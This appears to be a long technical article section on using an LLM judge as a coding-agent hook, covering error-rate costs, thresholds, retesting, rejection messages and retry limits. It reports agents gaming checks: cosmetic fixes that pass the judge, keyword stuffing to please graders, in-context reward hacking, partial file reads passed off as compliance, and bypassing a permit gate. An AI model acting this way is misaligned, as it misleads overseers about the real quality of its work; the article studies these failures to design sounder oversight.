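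Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while chance would give 33%.

None of these studies tested judges on a single coding rule, but they give little reason to run three judges on every edit. Adding a second judge only for rejections takes fewer model calls. If the hook blocks only when both judges reject, and their errors are independent, the example's false-rejection rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the miss rate rises from 15% to 28%. Shared errors will make the gain smaller, so the developer should measure the pair's combined error rates on the labelled edits rather than calculate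 them from each judge's rates.

### Weighing a false rejection against a miss

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of each error. The merge-conflict judge accepted no bad results but rejected 64 of 181 good ones. That is tolerable in a research tool whose makers wanted to avoid overstating success. A hook with the same error rate would block more than a third of the agent's acceptable work.

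Suppose a false rejection costs ten minutes, because the agent rewrites good code and the developer has to sort it out. A miss costs 30 minutes, because someone has to find and repair the violation later. The developer can choose between the strict judge from the example and a lenient version that catches 70% of violations and wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable edits. Over 400 edits with 20 violations, the costs are:

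| Setting | Misses | False rejections | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge | 20 | 0 | 600 minutes |
| Strict judge | 3 | 19 | 280 minutes |
| Lenient judge | 6 | about 4 | about 220 minutes |

The lenient judge is the better choice here. The strict one avoids three more misses but makes 15 more false rejections, so it is better only if a miss does more than five times as much harm as a false rejection. If the rule were about leaking passwords, the strict judge would clearly be better. Even the strict judge is better than none in this example, although more than half of its rejections are wrong.

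The same costs give a threshold for a judge that returns a probability. Rejecting an edit is worthwhile when the expected cost of accepting it is higher:

probability × 30 > (1 − probability) × 10

Rejecting and allowing an edit have the same expected loss when the probability that it breaks the rule is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, so the hook should reject any edit above that probability. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false rejection divided by the sum of the losses from a false rejection and a missed violation.

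This works only if the probabilities are realistic, meaning that about a quarter of the edits rated at 25% break the rule. A confidence score that a model writes in its reply may not be realistic in this sense. It is safer to try several thresholds on the labelled edits and choose the one whose mistakes do the least total harm. This choice belongs in the revision stage, before the final test, because picking the best of several thresholds on the final edits would overstate how well the judge performs.

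### When to test again

The measured error rates apply to one judge, one agent and one version of the rule. A change to any of them calls for a new test, but not always for new labels:

| Change | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| New judge model, prompt or input | Run the new version on the existing labelled edits, then on some that have not guided any revision |
| New agent model | Collect and label edits by the new agent, and estimate its base rate |
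| Changed rule | Relabel the edits the change affects, then run the judge again |

Developers can reuse the labeled edits to test a new judge, but they need new edits when the agent changes, because the new agent may break the rule in ways the old one didn't. Once a developer has adjusted the prompt in response to the final test, the test edits belong with the revision set, and hamel.dev recommends a fresh, untouched test set.

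The judge can also change without the developer doing anything, because providers sometimes update hosted models silently, as Norman and colleagues warn. Testing the judge every month on the same small set of labelled edits can reveal a large shift in its error rates. If they have risen, the developer can set `TRIAL` back to `True`, so that the judge keeps logging its verdicts but no longer blocks.

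## What the agent does after a rejection

A rejection keeps bad code out of the file, but the project benefits only if the agent then writes something better. The judge's error rates don't show whether it does. The agent receives the reason as text, like the result of any other tool call, and can respond in several ways. For the orders function, they look like this:

| Response | Example | What the logs show |
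| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the fault | Removes the handler, so errors reach the caller | A rejection, then an accepted edit without the fault |
| Makes a cosmetic change | Logs the error but still returns an empty list | One or more rejections, then an accepted edit with the fault still in it |
| Alternates between two versions | Removes the handler, then restores it because a second hook objects that the page could crash | A rejected version that returns after a different one |
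| Gives up correct code | Drops a sound retry loop that the judge mistook for a swallowed error | A false rejection, then an accepted edit that does less |
| Carries on regardless | Abandons the function, or changes the file through the shell | No later edit to that function, or a changed file without a verdict |

The judge log from the trial run covers most of this, because each entry contains the session, the resulting file and the verdict. The script should also log the edits that its filter accepts. Otherwise the best repair of the orders function leaves no entry, since a file without any handler never reaches the judge.

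A program can detect when an earlier version of the code reappears, but a person has to read the code to tell a repair from a cosmetic change, because the judge accepts both. To identify an agent that ignores the rejection and continues, the developer needs the session's transcript, which Ctrl+O opens in Claude Code, and a list of changed files from `git`.

### Real and cosmetic repairs

The best figures on how agents respond to automatic feedback come from *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026). After every turn in which an agent changed code, a program measured each changed function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. The agent then received a list of the functions above a limit of 6. A control group received the same instructions just as often, but without the measurements. Nothing blocked the agents if they ignored the feedback.

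The four models mostly acted on the reports. They revisited 54% to 88% of the listed functions when rebuilding Python libraries, and 87% to 94% when extending their own programs. By the end, 46% to 94% of the listed functions met the limit on the first task and 94% to 97% on the second. In the control group, only 1% to 18% of the over-limit functions that the agents edited met the limit.

Some of the improvement may be cosmetic. An agent can bring a function under the limit by moving half of it into a new function, which leaves the program as complicated as before. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged eligible functions with a single caller back into that caller. For three of the models, only 3% to 46% of the improvement remained on the library task and 8% to 18% on the other. Splitting a long function is often good practice, so the improvement that disappeared wasn't worthless,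 but the score overstated how much simpler the code had become.

Agents can also satisfy a hook's wording but miss its purpose. In *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a developer describes a hook that occasionally ordered Claude to reread a file of coding rules and confirm that it had. Claude opened the right file and gave the confirmation each time, but it limited how much it read. On seven occasions it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, skipping about four-fifths of the file.

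This was visible in the transcript because each tool call included the line limit. The developer traced the habit to the hook firing twice in a row, which made the second reading pointless. A hook that fires needlessly may lead the agent to give only perfunctory responses for the rest of the session. This is one developer's interpretation of one session.

### Correct code lost to a false rejection

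According to Anthropic, after a false rejection in auto mode, the agent usually retries once and then finds another approach. This does little harm when the agent was trying to run a command and another command will do. When the hook checks code quality, however, the alternative may be worse code.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to false feedback. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests for each of 184 programming problems, so a correct program would fail both. At each turn, the model received one failing test, which could be right or wrong, and revised its program. All six models solved fewer problems as the turns went on, and for most of them the largest drop came at the first revision.

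GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last. It often changed a program to fit a wrong test and changed it back when a correct one appeared, which is the alternating pattern in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built on its mistake, and its programs kept getting worse, although they kept improving on the same kind of problem when the tests were right. For most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem and solve a different one. Crude tricks such as hard-coding the expected answer were relatively rare.

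If the judge wrongly rejects an agent's retry loop, the agent could similarly conclude that the project forbids retries and avoid them for the rest of the session. Agents may defend their code better against a judge than the models did in this experiment, because those models date from 2025 and a failed test is more convincing than a judge's opinion. But a hook can also apply more pressure, because the agent can't keep the correct version while the judge rejects it.

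### Why approval can rise without quality

Suppose the judge misses 15% of violations, as in the earlier example, and an agent answers every rejection with another cosmetic variant. If each variant independently had a 15% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³), and at least one of eight would pass 73% of the time. The log would show a series of rejections followed by an approval.

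Verdicts on similar variants aren't independent, so random changes would work more slowly than if each verdict were independent. But the agent bases its changes on the judge's reasons, which point to what the judge looks for.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system for improving prompts. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviewed documents for compliance, and a judge graded the agent's explanations. The judge favored certain keywords, so the rewriting model instructed the agent to put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

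Wahi points out that a model can end up satisfying the grader but not the task if it retains every objection to its earlier drafts. A coding agent also keeps objections in its context, but only those from its own session.

Swallowed errors may be particularly easy to disguise. One of Wahi's judges rated a code library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, even though the library's catch-all handlers silently discarded every error.

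Chen and colleagues explain that a model that keeps revising its work can start to exploit vague or faulty feedback without any further training. This effect, called in-context reward hacking, has been known since 2024, when Pan and colleagues and McKee-Reid and colleagues described it.

Newer evidence shows the problem in coding agents. *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly revised code to raise a visible score. In 73.8% of the optimizations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the visible score improved but the real objective didn't. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model it tested tried to game the grading, even in an environment hardened against this. The rates are probably far lower with hooks, because an agent that has to satisfy a hook while finishing a task is under much less pressure than one that has to maximize a score.

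A miss rate measured on first attempts may be too low for later ones, so developers would benefit from labelling a separate sample of edits that the judge accepted after rejecting an earlier version. If many of these edits still contain the fault, the judge's rejections are leading the agent to hide it. Where a fixed rule can also check part of the result, its rejection should stand whatever the judge decides, as in Wahi's system.

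### What the rejection message should contain

A useful message identifies the offending line, states the rule, gives an acceptable alternative and explains when to ask the user. For the orders function, it could be:

```text
Rejected line in orders.py: return []
Rule: Do not swallow exceptions; let network errors reach the caller.
Reason: The caller cannot tell a failed request from a customer without orders.
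Acceptable: Remove the handler, or log the error and raise it again.
If the task needs this fallback, or you think this rejection is wrong,
do not look for another way to get the same result. Ask the user.
```

The judge only needs to supply the quotation and the reason. The developer can write the rest of the message in advance, since it is the same for every violation of the rule. The judge then doesn't have to suggest a fix, and asking it for one tends to make it reject correct code more often.

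The last two lines give the agent an alternative to making good code worse after a false rejection. Anthropic's auto mode does something similar: each denial includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In an unattended run, the message should instead tell the agent to leave that part undone and list it in its final report.

The experiment by Chapados and colleagues is the closest test of specific feedback, because the control group differed mainly in not receiving the functions' names and measurements. Naming the functions reduced the concentration of complexity for all four models on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, the reduction was smaller and clear for only two models.

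The benefit of adding details varied widely. When Claude Haiku 5.5 extended its own programs, the general reminder lowered the share of complexity in overly complex functions by 38 percentage points, and naming the functions lowered it by only 4.5 more, since little was left to remove. All four models also responded more strongly to the complexity report when it came alone than when a report on untested lines came with it. A hook that enforces several rules may therefore work better if it sends one complaint at a time.

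Two smaller studies point the same way:

- *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (2026) had a model write programs that control network traffic. After two rounds of feedback, every program compiled and passed the checks for running in the Linux kernel, but some still failed on performance. The paper's explanation is that the compiler's messages named particular functions and variables. Compilation errors may also simply be easier to fix.
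- *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of review on 15 hard coding tasks. It solved 13 with a reviewer's critique, 13 when the reviewer also saw a linter's output, and 14 when the reviewer saw the error messages from tests. A difference of one task in a single run means little, but with test errors the model also needed fewer rounds (1.5 on average instead of 2.1) and less than half the tokens.

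None of these studies compared two wordings of the same rejection from a judge. The developer of the rereading hook also recommends explaining what a rule is for, which seems sensible, but these studies didn't test that either. The reason line in the example explains the rule's purpose by describing the harm to the caller.

### Limits that stop a loop

An agent that can't satisfy a hook may keep trying indefinitely. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes stop hooks whose bugs caused this, for example because a hook checked a file that the agent was still writing. Each time the agent tried to stop, the hook blocked it for a false reason, and this could go unnoticed if the agent was running unattended overnight.

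In version 2.1.147 and later, Claude Code overrides a stop hook that blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between, and ends the turn with a warning. Developers can raise this limit with the `CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP` variable, but Mensch advises against it because a hook that blocks so often is probably faulty.

The limit catches an agent that keeps replying with text, but a tool call between attempts, such as a file edit, restarts the count. An agent that alternates between two rejected versions could therefore continue for much longer. The limit applies only to stop hooks, not to hooks that reject edits.

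A stop hook's script can set a stricter limit itself. The event data includes `stop_hook_active`, which is `true` when the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook. If the script exits immediately in that case, as Martinelli's does, it blocks only once. It then can't cause a loop, but the agent can get past it by ignoring a single message.

With a prompt hook, the judge can also add `"impossible": true` to a rejection to indicate that the agent can never meet the condition. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then lets the agent stop. This is useful if, say, the tests need a database that isn't available.

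Auto mode counts denials instead. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands control to the user. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, auto mode ends the process.

Three rejections in a row suggest that the agent and the judge disagree about something in particular. The limit on total rejections is for an agent that keeps running into the rules, but it has to suit the judge's false-rejection rate. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, it takes about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 false rejections. At the example judge's 5%, it takes only 400 acceptable edits, so a long session could reach the limit through the judge's errors alone.

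The example hook can use its log to count the rejections in a row for each file:

```python
LIMIT = 3

def rejections_in_a_row():
    count = 0
    for line in log_path.read_text(encoding="utf-8").splitlines():
        old = json.loads(line)
        same_session = old["event"]["session_id"] == event["session_id"]
        same_file = old["event"]["tool_input"]["file_path"] == edit["file_path"]
        if same_session and same_file:
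            rejected = old["verdict"].startswith("REJECT")
            count = count + 1 if rejected else 0
    return count

decision = "ask" if rejections_in_a_row() >= LIMIT else "deny"
```

The script has to log the current verdict before it calls this function, then print `decision` as the `permissionDecision` for a rejected edit. On the third rejection in a row, `decision` is `"ask"`, which lets the user approve the edit. If nobody is there, `"ask"` has the same effect as a denial. For a rule about code quality, an unattended hook could accept the third version and mark it for review. Wahi's system instead abandons the change after three failed attempts and restores the last good version, which is safer when a bad change would do more harm than an unfinished task.

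### The complaint that Claude 4.7 ignored stop hooks

In *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks* (April 24, 2026), a Hacker News user described a hook that blocked Claude from stopping if it had changed source files without running the tests afterwards. The user wrote that the hook had worked perfectly with earlier models, but that Claude 4.7 "routinely ignores the hook rules". In classicpsy's thread *How to Handle Claude's Stubbornness?*, another user described a similar hook that did keep Claude working until a script passed.

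The block may never have taken effect because the script printed malformed JSON. In the post, the reason given in the JSON decision runs over several lines, and JSON doesn't allow unescaped line breaks inside a string. If the real script printed it like that, Claude Code would have treated the output as malformed and let the agent stop. The lack of exit code 2 wouldn't be the fault, since Anthropic documents printing a JSON decision and ending with exit code 0 as a valid way to block. Malformed JSON wouldn't explain why the hook had worked before, unless Claude Code had also changed.

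Another possible explanation is that the hook blocked the stop but Claude didn't run the tests. A stop hook can keep the turn going and give the agent a reason, but it can't make the agent act on that reason. If the agent keeps replying with only a closing message, it reaches the limit of eight and the turn ends. If a new model does this more often, that would fit the timing of the complaint.

The message's wording may also have contributed. It began "MANDATORY TESTING REQUIREMENT VIOLATED" and then listed what Claude must do. A commenter on *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* argues that Claude takes such unexplained commands less seriously, but offers no test of this claim.

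The post doesn't include enough detail to tell whether the agent continued despite the rejection or the hook failed, but a session's transcript and debug log would. If the transcript shows the hook's message followed by a reply without a tool call, the agent continued despite the rejection. If the transcript shows a hook error, or the debug log shows unreadable output, the hook failed. It is more robust to have the script run the tests itself and send the agent any failures, because this doesn't rely on the agent to run them.

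### A gate that locked out its own repair

A strict check can also block the people who need to fix it. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a rule-based gate for changes written by agents. Every pull request needed a permit file that declared the change's scope and risk and pointed to proof, such as passing tests. Agents still skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, partly because the hook that checked it before each push ran only if someone had installed it.

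Claude wrote most of the repairs to the gate, and each one introduced a new gap. Eventually, one hook regenerated the proof file at every push, while a new check blocked any push with uncommitted changes. The regenerated file counted as an uncommitted change, so nobody could push anything, including a repair to the gate.

Later, the gate worked as designed but let through a change that crashed nearly every page. The agent had filed the right paperwork, and the tests had passed because they checked the page while it was still loading. Meiklejohn rolled back three releases directly on the hosting service, because reverting them through the gate would have taken about ten minutes during a live event.

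The gate didn't use a judge, but a judge hook can fail in the same ways. Its developer should be able to turn it off without the hook's approval. In Claude Code, setting `"disableAllHooks": true` normally does this. Meiklejohn also had to fix what the gate measured, because a permit proves only that the agent filled in a form. The fix included a test that fails if a page crashes in the browser. A judge's acceptance is also limited, since it proves only that the judge found no violation.

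### Does enforcement improve the finished code?

No one appears to have published a controlled test of a judge hook that blocks a coding agent's edits. Zhou and colleagues found that explicit checks made agents follow more of a user's rules, but they did not measure the quality of the finished software. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment on feedback from static analysis in agent loops but has no results yet.

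The nearest substitute is again the complexity experiment. Chapados and colleagues also ran hidden tests on the finished code. The table compares agents that received both the complexity and the coverage reports with agents that received only the reminder, averaged over the four models:

| Task | Change in the share of complexity in overly complex functions | Change in hidden-test score (95% interval) |
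| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild Python libraries | −7.8 points | +3.1 points (−0.1 to +6.3) |
| Extend the agent's own programs | −23.6 points | −1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1) |
| Update published projects | −0.4 points | +2.7 points (−0.2 to +5.6) |

The feedback clearly changed the properties it measured, but had no clear effect on whether the code worked. There may have been a small loss on the second task, since two other analyses of the same data found one. The researchers expect simpler code to help later, when agents have to extend much larger programs, but their experiment couldn't test that. The experiment also used fixed measurements, which are more reliable than a judge's verdicts.

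*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) is less encouraging about feedback loops. After reviewing 628 studies, Kadam re-ran ten techniques for improving generated code, giving each the same number of model calls. One technique sent a static analyzer's warnings back to the model. Kadam compared this with generating several versions and picking the best using a ranking based partly on the analyzer. The feedback loop did better only on the number of issues the analyzer counted, and a model judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested.

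On an older benchmark, the loop also reduced the share of correct programs by up to 9.9 percentage points compared with a single attempt. That drop didn't appear on recent contest problems, so it may reflect the benchmark more than the loop. Still, the developer could have used the hook's extra model calls to generate several attempts and keep the best.

#### Test-driven development with and without the discipline

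*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article by a Thoughtworks technologist on martinfowler.com, tests whether a coding agent gets better results when told to follow test-driven development than when left alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to a small, a medium and a larger task, some with those instructions and some without. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the solutions without knowing which had been written with the instructions.

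The test-driven and ordinary solutions showed no clear difference, and Opus usually ranked the ordinary ones higher on the small and medium tasks. A stronger prompt with more emphasis on refactoring produced one test-driven solution that ranked first and another that ranked last. On the larger task, the ordinary workflow produced both the best and the worst solution.

The article also used mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch. On the medium task, tests from the ordinary workflow caught 84% and 90% of the faults. Tests from the test-driven workflow caught 77% and 81% with the first prompt, and 81% and 90% with the stronger one. The test-driven runs used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, though many were cheap cached tokens.

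Opus later read the session records and suggested that the ordinary runs did better because the agent designed the whole solution before writing any code. In the test-driven runs, the agent built the design one small test at a time and seldom revisited it. Some agents also skipped the step of watching a test fail, or wrote tests that compared the program's output with itself.

All this is weak evidence against test-driven agents, because there were only a few runs on small new programs and the measure of quality was largely Opus's judgment. Its rankings also weren't stable. The medium task used the same two ordinary solutions in all three rounds, and Opus ranked one of them higher in the first round but lower in the other two, although the scoring had also changed in between.

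The article also doesn't test enforcement, because the agents had only a prompt to follow. A hook such as TDD Guard could have stopped them from skipping steps, but Nizar's experience with it suggests that this wouldn't have improved the design. A rule about the result, such as a minimum mutation score, lets the agent plan in whatever way works best.

A developer can run a small version of the missing experiment by having the hook randomly assign each session to one of three settings: the judge blocks, the judge only logs its verdicts, or the agent receives a fixed reminder of the rule before each edit. Someone who doesn't know the setting then compares the finished code, along with test results, time and cost. Without the reminder group, the developer could credit the judge with an improvement that repeating the rule would have achieved.
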